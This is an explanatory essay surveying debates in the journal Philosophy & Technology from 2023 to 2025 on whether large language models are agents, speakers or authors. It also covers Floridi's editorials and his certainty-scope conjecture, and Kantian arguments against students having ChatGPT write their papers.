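# The journal Philosophy and Technology on generative AI, 2023 to 2025

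## What is the journal, and what did it publish about generative AI?

*Philosophy & Technology* is a peer-reviewed journal, published by Springer, on the concepts behind technologies and their practical consequences. It accepts work from any philosophical tradition. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Yale University, was editor-in-chief throughout 2023 to 2025 and still held the post in April 2026. That month, the journal's homepage listed 1.5 million downloads for 2025, up from 1.1 million in 2024.

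OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next three years, the journal published many papers on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind such chatbots. Contributors disagreed about whether the models act or speak, whether they can be authors, what people lose by letting them write, and how they should behave.

Much of this disagreement took the form of commentaries, which are short published responses to a paper, and the author's published replies to them. Full articles go through double-blind review (authors and reviewers do not know each other's names), which takes three months on average. The short pieces can move much faster. The journal received and accepted Battisti's (2025) reply to a critic, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, on the same day. That leaves hardly any time for outside review,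 so it is safer to read such a piece as a considered opinion than as a refereed result. The journal still publishes these exchanges. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend their Kantian argument about LLMs against objections by Martin Sticker.

The Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the national library of the Netherlands, lists the journal's titles issue by issue, and these lists give a rough sense of how much the journal published on generative AI. In the first issue of 2023, 1 of 17 titles mentions ChatGPT, LLMs, chatbots or generative AI, and it belongs to an editorial by Floridi. The count was 3 of 43 in the first issue of 2024 and 7 of 51, about 14 per cent, in the second issue of 2025. At least 12 of those 51 titles indicate a commentary, reply or response.

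These figures are based on titles alone, so they miss, for example, a 2024 paper on "machine-assertions" and a 2025 paper on love letters written by AI. Even so, most of each issue was about other topics, such as sentencing algorithms, face recognition and the privacy of animals.

### How the models work, and a term from the philosophy of language

An LLM is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. After "the cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.3, "floor" 0.15 and "theorem" almost nothing. The system then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole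 passage is the product of the single steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. Because the system usually draws its tokens at random, the same question can get different answers when repeated.

A model with only this training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common in what people write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is further training that deals with this. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements, so that it gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer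 A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

which comes to one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A pulls ahead. The developers then adjust the LLM so that high-scoring answers become more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The finished system still draws one token after another. What RLHF changes is which continuations are probable, and it does so according to the preferences of whoever did the marking.

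Several of the journal's authors also rely on the idea of a speech act, which goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is something a person does in saying words, such as asserting or promising. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" is making a promise, not describing one, and takes on an obligation by saying it. An actor who speaks the same line on stage takes on no obligation, so saying the words is not enough to perform the act.

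### An exchange over a definition

The dispute about what "generative AI" means is a good example of the journal's format. It began with *Defining Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Ronge, Maier and Rathgeber from the Munich School of Philosophy, which the journal published in 2025 as *Towards a Definition of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Ronge and his co-authors deny both that engineers have an exact definition of the term and that everyone else uses a vaguer version of it.

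Engineers use a related term, "generative model", for a statistical model that approximates the probability distribution behind a set of data, so that one can draw new examples from it. Its counterpart, the discriminative model, sorts examples into classes, as a spam filter does. For an observation *x* and a class *y*, a discriminative model estimates *P*(*y*|*x*) directly, while a generative model estimates the joint probability *P*(*x*,*y*), from which one can calculate *P*(*y*|*x*) using Bayes' theorem.

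The phrase "generative AI" does not appear in the papers that introduced the main techniques. Ronge and colleagues trace its first explicit use to a 2010 dissertation, where it meant systems that generate new goals for themselves. It appeared in roughly its present sense in 2015, in a single passing mention in a paper connected with Twitter bots. Web searches for it rose sharply only in the second half of 2022. By this account, people outside the technical field gave the term its meaning.

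The rest of the argument relies on two cases. BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018. It learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence from the context on both sides, whereas GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, uses only the words that came before. Google meant BERT for tasks such as classification, but researchers got it to write text without changing its core design. Specialists still disagree about whether it was a generative model all along.

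AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Version 3 contains a diffusion model, which produces its output by removing noise in many small steps. Version 2 has no diffusion model, so only version 3 is generative by the technical criterion. But scientists told Ronge and colleagues that version 2 already generated new and useful results for their purposes.

BERT is a stronger case than AlphaFold, because the experts disagree about how to apply their own criterion to it. The AlphaFold evidence consists of personal communications and a few phrases from research articles, and a biologist who writes that a program "generates" a structure may just be using an ordinary verb. But technical sources show that even the engineers' narrower term is imprecise. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) says it is unreasonable to expect full consensus on a definition,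 and notes that not all generative models are probabilistic. But Ronge and colleagues quote a textbook that says a generative model must contain a random element.

In place of a technical definition, Ronge and colleagues propose four aspects that organise the public debate:

- **Multimodality.** The systems handle text, images and sound, and can take their own output back as input. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also generates something new, namely moves, yet hardly anybody calls it generative AI.
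- **Interaction.** Laypeople can use the systems in ordinary language.
- **Flexibility.** ELIZA, a chat program of the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, needed a new set of rules for any other subject. GPT does not.
- **Productivity.** People expect gains from these systems in nearly every kind of work.

The list is open-ended, and no single item on it is enough to make a system generative AI. A program from 2014 answered typed questions about pictures, so it was multimodal and interactive. But it worked with fixed categories, and Ronge and colleagues think few people would call it generative AI.

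The commentary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is by Bianchini (2025), a philosopher at the University of Bologna. He accepts that technical and public usage differ, and suggests this is because the people who developed the techniques may never have had a "generative" purpose in mind. He also distinguishes between how generative a system is, how generative its behaviour looks, and how generative its users take it to be. The third makes the definition depend partly on the user, much as philosophers once argued over whether intelligence is something observers attribute to a machine.

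Bianchini thinks flexibility matters more than the other aspects because it leads people to treat the system as they would treat a person. He finds the reuse of output as input more distinctive than interaction in general, because this reuse happens through a conversation with the user. He calls productivity the most tangential of the four and suggests that autonomy, the capacity to produce results that need little or no human correction, is at least as relevant.

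Ronge and colleagues grant in their article that generative AI is in itself no more productive than other AI, and that spam filters and predictive maintenance have saved work for years. Bianchini grants that autonomy is a general characteristic of AI, so it doesn't distinguish generative AI from other AI any better than productivity, the feature he wants to give less weight. He had already accepted the main claim of Ronge and colleagues, who answered him with a four-page reply in the same issue. In a further paper, listed in the PhilPeople directory of philosophers, Maier and his co-authors set aside whether generative AI is a creative agent and ask what role it has as a medium of creative practice. Bianchini closes with a similar thought, that these systems no longer work merely as passive instruments.

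The exchange continued in 2026 but was no longer about the definition. Francesco Branda discussed Bianchini's commentary in a paper on how AI shapes thinking, and Bianchini (2026) responded in March with *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*. He agrees with Branda that AI is not a neutral tool for producing knowledge, and he worries that summaries and drafts from LLMs will make everyone's ideas and style more alike.

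Bianchini and Branda disagree about Branda's concept of the "Thinkframe". It builds on "System 0", a proposal to treat a person and an AI in constant interaction as another cognitive system, alongside the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Branda extends this from individuals to groups who think together through social networks and shared platforms. Bianchini objects that Branda has yet to explain how a Thinkframe differs from other cases in which people and tools share cognitive work, or what exactly the AI contributes to it. The objection is fair, and the four aspects have a similar problem, since each feature is also found in systems outside the class.

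### Floridi's editorials

Floridi took part in these debates as well as presiding over them. Under the rules of *Philosophy & Technology*, the editor-in-chief does not publish original research articles in the journal, so his contributions appear as editorials. The main ones on AI and its setting are these:

- *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023): LLMs can act successfully without understanding anything.
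- *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023): European and American lawmakers are converging on a definition of AI.
- *The Hardware Turn in the Digital Discourse* (2024): debate about digital technology has swung towards hardware, and this carries a risk.
- *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble* (2024): the AI boom has the marks of earlier speculative bubbles.
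- *Content Studies* (2025): the analysis, evaluation and design of content deserve an academic discipline of their own.
- *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025): an AI system gives up certainty as it gains breadth.

Only the bubble editorial makes a prediction that can be checked against events. Floridi compares the AI boom with the dot-com bubble of 1995 to 2000, the telecom bubble of 1996 to 2002, the Chinese tech bubble, the cryptocurrency boom and the tech stock bubble. He finds the same features in all five: a technology that really might be disruptive, speculation that runs ahead of what it can do, new ways of valuing companies that justify the prices, a rush of small private investors, and inadequate regulation. Since AI shows these features too, he expects the bubble to burst, and he thinks the task is to limit the damage through sustainable business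 models, real applications and better rules.

A bubble in AI would not make the technology worthless, since the internet outlived the dot-com crash. DirectIndustry (2024), a trade magazine, cited the editorial's comparison with electricity alongside Amara's law, the adage that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The five cases chosen are all bubbles, which weakens the argument because they cannot show how often a boom with the same features ends without a crash.

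More than two years later, the burst Floridi forecast has not come. This is weaker evidence against him than it may seem, because bubbles can last for years. By the editorial's dates, the dot-com bubble lasted five years and the telecom bubble six, while the AI boom is only four years old if it began with ChatGPT. AI companies had extraordinary valuations and limited profits when the editorial appeared, so a better test of the forecast is whether profits catch up with such valuations.

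## Are language models agents, and can they say anything?

Just over three months after ChatGPT's release, Floridi (2023) argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that LLMs are a new kind of agent, although they do not think, reason or understand.

Floridi's argument starts from how LLMs handle text. He writes that every text is already present in the dictionary and needs only the right arrangement of words. The words are present in the alphabet, the letters in strings of zeros and ones, and the zeros and ones in physical states such as high or low current. AI now manages those states so well that readers often cannot tell the resulting texts from human ones. LLMs work statistically on the form of text, without using meaning at any of these levels, and arrive at results that people reach through meaning.

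Floridi asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. The answer must be Laura, because she is her mother's daughter and her mother has only one. ChatGPT got it wrong, with an answer Floridi calls "kindly idiotic". He took this to illustrate a mechanism that understands nothing of the text it handles. He put his verdict in the past tense because LLMs keep learning and such errors tend not to last.

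Critics had been calling LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, meaning that the models repeat text without understanding it. Floridi agrees that LLMs lack understanding, but not that they merely repeat text. He points out that parrots have an intelligence of their own, and that LLMs restructure what they have absorbed into new texts. He compares them instead to a search engine's autocomplete, or to lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and hand in a coherent essay without having understood much.

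Floridi's last step is to argue that an LLM can act successfully, and learn to act better, without understanding anything. A sea wave also makes a difference to the world, but it can make only that difference and cannot learn to make a better one. ChatGPT, by contrast, outperformed its predecessor GPT-3 because OpenAI had improved its answers with reinforcement learning. Floridi concludes that successful action no longer requires intelligence, and he calls this *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding.

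### The failures of 2023

Floridi's editorial cites an early version of *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (Arkoudas 2023), which the journal published later that year. Arkoudas argues that the technology has matured too far for the parrot label, but that LLMs' reasoning is much more limited than people commonly think. He gives many examples, including ChatGPT's claim that 1 is greater than 1, which appears in the rest of the paper's title.

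Anyone who understands "greater than" knows that nothing is greater than itself and can reject the claim without calculating, so the mistake has little to do with arithmetic. Researchers often classify such failures as problems with "compositionality", roughly the ability to work out a whole from its parts, but Arkoudas finds the term too vague. He tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 when he wrote.

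These failures are now in the past. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof and reject the proof if any step doesn't follow.

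The claim that LLMs are poor reasoners no longer holds, although it was reasonable about the ChatGPT of early 2023. The comparison with lazy students no longer holds either, since an LLM has settled a problem that mathematicians had left open for 35 years.

Floridi's main thesis still stands, because it never limited what a system without understanding can achieve. A Lean check establishes that a proof is correct, regardless of who or what wrote it.

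But if ChatGPT's wrong answer about Laura was evidence that it understood nothing, then right answers to far harder questions ought to be some evidence that newer models do understand. If performance is no evidence either way, the Laura question never supported the thesis, which then depends entirely on the claim that LLMs work on form alone. That claim is weaker than it looks, because one can also describe a brain as cells passing signals, without mentioning meaning, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. Floridi would have to say what the brain has that the model lacks, and he grants that neuroscience has only begun to explore how people understand.

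### What counts as an agent

Other critics doubt that LLMs are agents. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects both parts of the phrase "intelligence-free agent".

Van Lier disputes the label "intelligence-free". She argues that an LLM produces meaningful text only together with a user, who chooses the prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections. She borrows the term collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who describes automated cars and weapons as agents that act under human supervision. If the agent is the LLM and the user together, it includes someone who understands. This is a fair description of much everyday use. But van Lier grants that the system itself generates text without understanding, and Floridi's claim is about the system. The user can also contribute very little. For example, someone who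 asks for a proof and has Lean check it need not be able to follow the proof.

Van Lier's objection to "agent" is stronger. In a 2004 paper, Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system, situated in an environment, that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it. They accepted that on this definition a human being called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that a word covering both is no more informative than "cause" or "force", so any further meaning has to come from adjectives, as in "moral agent" or "intelligence-free agent". She wants to keep the word for entities that some things are "up to".

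Van Lier's test case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs chemistry experiments and a robot carries them out. The system generates its own hypotheses, which only the researcher could do before, but its designers have largely fixed how it does this, and the equipment limits what it can try. One could call it an agent or high-level automation. She does not decide which it is, and thinks the narrower definition is useful because it makes people argue about such cases.

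But Floridi and Sanders added three criteria to their first definition: an agent interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can alter the rules by which it changes. An earthquake fails the third, and the 2023 editorial makes the same point with a sea wave. So van Lier is wrong to say that Floridi already counts every artificial system as an agent. The criteria are still easy to meet, however. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up would meet all three, though few people would say that it decides whether the heating comes on.

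In 2025 Floridi developed his position in the journal as the "multiple realisability of agency". Philosophers of mind call a property multiply realisable if things with very different make-up can have it, as octopuses and humans can both feel pain. Animals, companies and programs may likewise all be agents without working alike inside. This gives Floridi a reason, missing from the editorial, why the absence of a mind should not disqualify LLMs. It also shifts the question from whether AI really thinks to what kind of agents these systems are, a change proposed in the Moritz College of Law's notice of one of his talks, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*.

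The thesis cannot show that LLMs are agents, though. To know whether something realises agency in a new way, one first needs to know what agency is, and that is what the critics dispute. Wong (2025) lists Floridi's editorial among works that simply assume that artificial systems can act. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make the same complaint and then apply conditions of their own, which they take from embodied theories of mind:

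- An autonomous agent is the product of its own activity. An LLM is not, and its activity does not even directly affect it.
- An autonomous agent generates its own norms or goals. An LLM does not.
- An autonomous agent is the origin and sustained source of its dealings with its environment. An LLM meets this condition only in part.

The remark about activity in the first condition is awkward for Floridi, because his contrast with the sea wave relies on learning. Developers train the model, and once they release it, its internal numbers normally stay fixed, however many conversations it has. The model can adapt to what a user wrote earlier in the same conversation, but doing so does not change those numbers.

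In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) gives each system a profile instead of looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. The profile has five dimensions, which are goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. This resolves part of the dispute, since an LLM can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. But some questions, such as whether a chatbot has made a promise, still need a yes or no answer.

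### Gubelmann's argument about speech acts

Gubelmann's 2024 paper in the journal, *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)*, answers that question with no. The argument is short:

1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts.
2. Speech acts are actions, and actions require intentions.
3. LLMs have no intentions.
4. Therefore LLMs are not speakers.

Gubelmann imagines a tortoise whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the solution to a passer-by's deepest problem. The tortoise has not told the passer-by anything, because it had no intention to help. ChatGPT gives good advice far more often than a tortoise would, but for Gubelmann this does not make up for the lack of an intention to help.

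Most philosophers of action accept the second premise, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Gubelmann supports it by comparing ChatGPT with a human adviser. If a person gave someone useless advice on hunting deer, one could ask whether it was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to protect the deer. He thinks the same advice from ChatGPT could only be a malfunction. Similarly, he says that an imagined robot policeman deciding whether to fine a speeding driver or give a warning could get a case wrong but, unlike a human officer, could not set out to wrong the driver.

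Instructing a chatbot to mislead hunters is an easy way to make it seem to pass this test. Gubelmann replies that the goal of protecting the deer must come from the system's own goal-setting, and not be another mechanism that somebody imposed from outside. So however deliberate the system's behaviour looks, it can't settle the matter without an account of where the system's goals came from.

Gubelmann draws on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch shows the time because a watchmaker made it for that purpose, and it has no goal of continuing to exist. Even a single cell maintains its membrane, takes in energy and repairs itself, and it dies when it stops. Survival is a goal the cell has simply by being what it is. Gubelmann claims that only organisms, starting with single cells, have goals of their own, though he does not say that cells act intentionally. LLMs are artefacts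 whose goals come from their makers, so he concludes that they cannot have intentions.

There are reasons to doubt this. Every agent known so far has been an organism, but that does not show that only organisms can be agents. The cell did not choose its goal either, since natural selection shaped its drive to survive. Gubelmann can reply that the cell would stop being a cell without this drive, whereas an LLM would still be an LLM if people used it for something other than predicting words. But most human speech acts serve goals that are optional in the same way, since a person who stopped telling jokes, for example, would still be an organism.

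He also compares the LLM with a soldier under orders, who is less responsible for an act because somebody else set its goal. The comparison also weakens his case, because a soldier who passes on an order has certainly said something, so a goal set by somebody else does not rule out a speech act. The relevant difference may be that the soldier could refuse. Whether a system can refuse depends on its abilities, and not obviously on whether it is alive.

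Gubelmann himself thinks the distinction may not last, which is why his title includes "for now". He separates three kinds of autonomy: material (keeping oneself in existence), cognitive (finding one's own means to a goal) and moral (judging the goal itself). For Kant, only an organism could have the cognitive or the moral kind. But LLMs develop abilities in training that nobody programmed into them. In the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs, one component apparently learned to work out what pronouns refer to in three and a half days of training, though no engineer had given it that task. Gubelmann counts this as cognitive autonomy without material autonomy, which Kant's view rules out. He is therefore unsure why the other connections Kant drew between the three kinds should hold.

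He therefore treats LLMs as possible first steps towards non-biological organisms. He argues that if they ever became speakers, they would no longer be artificial in Kant's sense. A being with moral autonomy but no body to maintain would support the old dualist claim that minds can exist independently of any particular body. His argument does not depend on how well LLMs perform, so their mathematics in 2026 does not affect it.

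### Speaking on somebody's behalf

If nobody is speaking when a chatbot answers, it is hard to explain why people can rely on what it tells them, or complain when it is false. Arora's explanation, in a 2024 paper in the journal, is that some machine utterances are proxy assertions, made on behalf of the people who design or deploy the machine. When a bank's telephone system reads out a balance, for example, the bank has stated the figure. Arora rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that a machine's utterance is an assertion if it sounds like one and informs its audience as one would.

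Arora and Gubelmann agree that language models don't assert anything in their own right, but they disagree about whether an assertion takes place at all. Arora thinks one often does, and that a customer with a complaint knows whom to complain to.

Arora's account works well for the telephone system because the bank has decided in advance what the system may say. An LLM can produce sentences that nobody at the company has thought of, including some that everybody there would deny. A press officer can misspeak too, but knows the employer's position and can be asked to stick to it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a similar difficulty. It argues that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments towards the person addressed, and that treating the chatbot as a proxy does not establish who has taken them on. The paper finds that responsibility seems to fall on the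 chatbot itself, which is also an unsatisfactory result. For narrow systems, Arora's account is still the more plausible one. For an open-ended chatbot, it works best as a rule that whoever deploys the system must answer for what it tells people, whether or not they intended it to say those things.

### Certainty against scope

*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) is also about how far anyone can vouch for such a system. Older, rule-based AI can prove its results correct but handles only narrow, fully formalised problems. Generative AI accepts almost any input but offers no such proof. Floridi conjectures that no system can avoid this trade-off, and he expresses it as a formula.

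Let *M* be a system that turns inputs from a set *I* into outputs from a set *O*, and let Spec(*x*) be the correct answer to input *x*. Its certainty is

$$C(M)=1-\sup_{x\in I}\Pr[f_M(x)\neq \mathrm{Spec}(x)]$$

or one minus the chance of error on the worst input. This is a severe standard. A chatbot that is right about everything except one question, which it always gets wrong, has a certainty of zero. Its scope is

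$$S(M)=K(I)+K(O)$$

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The conjecture is that for some constant *k*, greater than 0 and less than 1, every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

$$C(M)\cdot S(M)\le k$$

A system with perfect certainty could then have a scope of at most *k*, and any system with a wider scope would make errors that training could not remove. Floridi corrected the formula after Alberto Messina found mistakes in the first version. He invited others to prove or refute it, and said that if forced to choose, he would expect it to hold only as an empirical regularity.

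The published replies include two preprints by Generoso Immediato, who has worked on driverless transport systems. In July 2025, Immediato objected in *Epistemic Trade-Off* that engineers cannot use the formula because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. He added that a system's reliability depends on its surroundings and on the people who supervise it, which the formula leaves out. He also thought that nobody could prove or disprove the formula, but by December he had disproved it himself.

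*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) considers the two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity in turn. In the "prefix" version, no valid program may be the beginning of another. This rules out the empty program, which is the beginning of every program, so every valid program is at least one bit long. *K*(*I*) and *K*(*O*) are therefore each at least 1, and scope is at least 2. With *k* below 1, certainty must stay below one half. This would mean that no system could be right even half the time on its hardest input, but a pocket calculator, which Floridi himself describes as infallible within its limits, is a counterexample.

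The "plain" version allows an empty program, so Immediato needs another argument. Because finite sets can be arbitrarily complex, he picks a set of outputs with complexity above *k* and lets the system match the specification exactly. Certainty is then 1 and scope is greater than *k*, so the inequality fails.

This second counterexample requires almost no ability. A device that receives one input and always returns the same correct answer will do, provided that its official list of possible outputs is long and irregular enough. A lookup table can have a wider "scope" than a chatbot because scope is measured by complexity. A short program can list every possible text of up to a million characters, so that enormous set has low complexity, while a list of a thousand random 100-bit strings has a complexity of more than 90,000 bits.

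Floridi could try to exclude such devices by saying they are not "sufficiently expressive". Immediato answers that this restriction would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the formula. He is right, and the formula is false as published. His objection does not refute the informal idea that nobody can guarantee perfect answers to unrestricted questions.

An LLM paired with a proof checker looks like a better challenge to that idea. The LLM could write proofs, and the system could release only those that Lean accepts. Whether this system has high certainty depends on what counts as a correct answer. If it must settle every mathematical statement, it will fail on some, since logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this. If "no proof found" is also acceptable, the system never gives a wrong answer, assuming Lean works correctly. But a useless system that always replied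 "no proof found" would never give a wrong answer either, so it would have the same certainty in Floridi's sense.

Floridi partly anticipates the pairing of an LLM with Lean. He recommends hybrid designs, with a small verified core inside a broad but fallible system, and would presumably count Lean as the core. He also cites Coq, an older proof checker, as an example of high certainty and narrow scope, and contrasts it with AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that solves a wide range of programming problems without any formal guarantee. Coq users had to construct the proofs themselves. Now that LLMs can write them, such a pair can handle far more mathematics, and the accepted proofs are as certain as before. The remaining limit is that somebody has to translate the question into the formal language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation matches what the person meant to ask.

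## Can ChatGPT be an author, and what is lost when people let it write for them?

If language models cannot perform speech acts, as Gubelmann argues, it is unclear who is speaking in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) begins with a student called Alice, who hands in a final paper whose entire text ChatGPT produced. Her teacher gives it an A+ and reports having learned something important from it.

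The teacher was praising Alice's insight and skill. She might also have asked Alice what a sentence meant, or expected her to regret an unkind one. None of this makes sense if ChatGPT wrote the text, even though every word is the same. Van Woudenberg and his co-authors use the term "attributability gap" for cases like this, where readers evaluate a text as somebody's work but there is nobody to evaluate.

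They argue that the idea of an author lets readers keep a record of how reliable a writer is, ask for explanations, decide what the writer deserves, judge how seriously to take the text, and work out who owes compensation or should receive royalties. For example, readers would take a declaration of war seriously if a president wrote it, but not if someone's little niece did.

There are three views of who wrote Alice's paper. Liberals say ChatGPT is the author. This fits how people talk, since a teacher who tells Alice "you didn't write this, ChatGPT did" seems to be telling the truth. Van Woudenberg and colleagues say the philosophers Coeckelbergh and Gunkel appear to be liberals, because the two reject the idea that authorship depends on a mind behind the words.

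Moderates say that ChatGPT can be an author without having a mind. One version uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and intentions because this helps predict what it will do. Van Woudenberg and his co-authors place Floridi at or near this position.

They defend the conservative view, that ChatGPT is not an author of the texts it produces. They read the teacher's remark as loose talk, like saying that an automatic door "knew I was there." They argue against the moderates that anyone who credits ChatGPT with writing a racist text should also be ready to blame it, and that blaming something that cannot feel guilt is pointless. But moderates can reply that the intentional stance is only a method of prediction. Chess players predict a program's moves by treating it as if it wants to win, and they don't blame it when it does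 win. The journal also published a five-page commentary on the paper, Fricker's *Comment on Article* (2024).

### The three grounds for the conservative view

Van Woudenberg and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot perform speech acts, lacks the right mental states and cannot take responsibility for its texts. Any one of these reasons would be enough if it were true and if authorship required what ChatGPT is said to lack.

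The argument about speech acts relies on the philosopher William Alston's account of assertion. For Alston, to assert something is to present it explicitly and take responsibility for its truth, which means opening oneself to blame if it is false. ChatGPT has produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam" more than once, but by Alston's standard it has never asserted this, because it cannot open itself to blame. The argument about speech acts is therefore another form of the argument about responsibility.

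Their second argument about assertion does not depend on responsibility. Some philosophers hold that nobody can assert what they do not know, and van Woudenberg and his co-authors say ChatGPT is right only by luck, because worse training data would have made it produce falsehoods just as easily. But a pupil with a good textbook would also have learned falsehoods from a bad one, and nobody concludes that the pupil knows nothing. Authors also do not always assert what they write, since a novelist who writes that a detective lives in Baker Street is not claiming that this is true.

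The argument about mental states is stronger. If ChatGPT has no intentions at all, its texts are more like tracks in the sand than like writing. But van Woudenberg and his co-authors require quite specific intentions. They define an author as someone who does "normal writing", which among other things requires knowing what one is writing about. The surrealists André Breton and Philippe Soupault wrote *Les champs magnétiques* (1920) without knowing in advance what it would say. Van Woudenberg and his co-authors treat this as an exception to normal writing but still call Breton and Soupault the book's authors, although by a strict reading of their definition it has none.

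They give two main reasons for thinking that ChatGPT has no beliefs or intentions. The first is that word prediction explains its output without them. The second is that nothing connects its processing to the outside world. It has no senses, and red apples play no part in why it writes "some apples are red." This second reason conflicts with their later suggestion that readers can learn from ChatGPT's statements what people who write online about a topic tend to say. If so, its output carries information about the world, since many of those people have seen apples. Returning to responsibility, they add that even a system that represents the world need not believe anything, because believers must answer for how they form their beliefs.

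Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, disputes this last ground. He criticises the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, for excluding AI systems as authors because they cannot take responsibility. Practical Ethics (2024), an Oxford blog, makes the same case more plainly. Sometimes none of a paper's human authors can really take responsibility for it, so it is arbitrary to demand this of a machine.

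Conservatives can fairly answer that readers can question and blame a biologist who cannot vouch for a colleague's statistics, but not ChatGPT. A six-year-old who writes a story is a harder case for them. If the story insults a neighbour, the parents will probably apologise, but the child is still its author, apparently because the child meant to tell it. So the conservative view depends mostly on the claim that ChatGPT has no intentions, although van Woudenberg and his co-authors say that their case rests on responsibility and related norms.

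Publishers need a rule on whether chatbots can be authors, even if philosophers disagree. In 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes *Philosophy & Technology*, issued a correction removing ChatGPT as the second author of a paper. It explained that authors must be accountable for an article and that LLMs cannot be. This rule works well for journals because it ensures that somebody will answer questions or retract a false result. Practical Ethics agrees that papers should have some human authors for now, so the remaining dispute is whether a system that does an author's share of the work should also be credited as an author. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* considers broadening the notion of responsibility to fit chatbots, but that would not help a journal much because a chatbot cannot pay damages.

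### Signing a text that somebody else produced

On the conservative view, a text from ChatGPT starts without an author but can acquire one. Van Woudenberg and his co-authors imagine a snail whose trail on a beach reads "I love you". Nobody has declared their love yet. If a woman then writes "Really!" beside it and signs her name, she has declared her love in the snail's words. In the same way, a printed card with the words "You can do it!" encourages people only once a friend has signed it.

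This makes Alice's case less clear than it first seemed, because she put her name on the paper. Van Woudenberg and his co-authors could reply that she never took on an author's responsibilities and could not explain the text if her teacher asked. But if she had studied it, come to agree with it and learned to defend every line, she would have a good claim to be its author, even though she would still have skipped the work the assignment was for.

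Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, explain what is wrong with skipping it. They limit their argument to "humanities papers", in which students give or assess reasons for a conclusion that matters, for example that eating meat is wrong. They find the usual objections to using ChatGPT incomplete:

- **It is cheating.** This holds only while the teacher forbids it. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School lets his students use ChatGPT and asks them to say how they did.
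- **Students lose a skill.** People have lost many skills without harm, such as changing a typewriter ribbon. London cab drivers memorise 25,000 streets, and drivers with satellite navigation manage without.
- **Writing is thinking.** Aylsworth and Castro have some sympathy with this one. But counting the blades of grass in a garden is also difficult mental work, so somebody has to say which thinking matters and why.

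Their own answer comes from Kant. What matters is autonomy, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends, and people owe it respect in themselves as well as in others. The argument has four steps:

1. People have a duty to cultivate their autonomy, because it is valuable for its own sake.
2. Someone with such a duty should take a good and unique opportunity to fulfil it, unless there is a good reason not to.
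3. Writing one's own humanities paper is an opportunity of this kind.
4. Therefore students should write their own humanities papers.

To support the first step, Aylsworth and Castro point out that anyone who argues against the value of autonomy has to use that capacity to weigh reasons. This shows that everyone needs the capacity, but not that it is valuable for its own sake. People also rely on maps, but value them only for getting somewhere.

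The second step allows some freedom, because nobody has to cultivate their autonomy at every moment. An example by the philosopher David Velleman illustrates the limit. A man who has decided to swim twice a week wakes up on a swimming day, with the pool open and nothing else to do, and stays in bed because he doesn't feel like going. If that counts as a good reason, he was never committed to swimming. For the third step, Aylsworth and Castro argue that students have just become free to choose their own lives, and that few will again have an expert comment on their reasoning about how to live.

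The most serious objection is that chatbots might make people more autonomous. Chess and go players now study with AI, and the best may be stronger than any before them. Aylsworth and Castro reply that Magnus Carlsen had mastered chess before AI could improve his game. A beginner who let a program choose every move would never learn to play.

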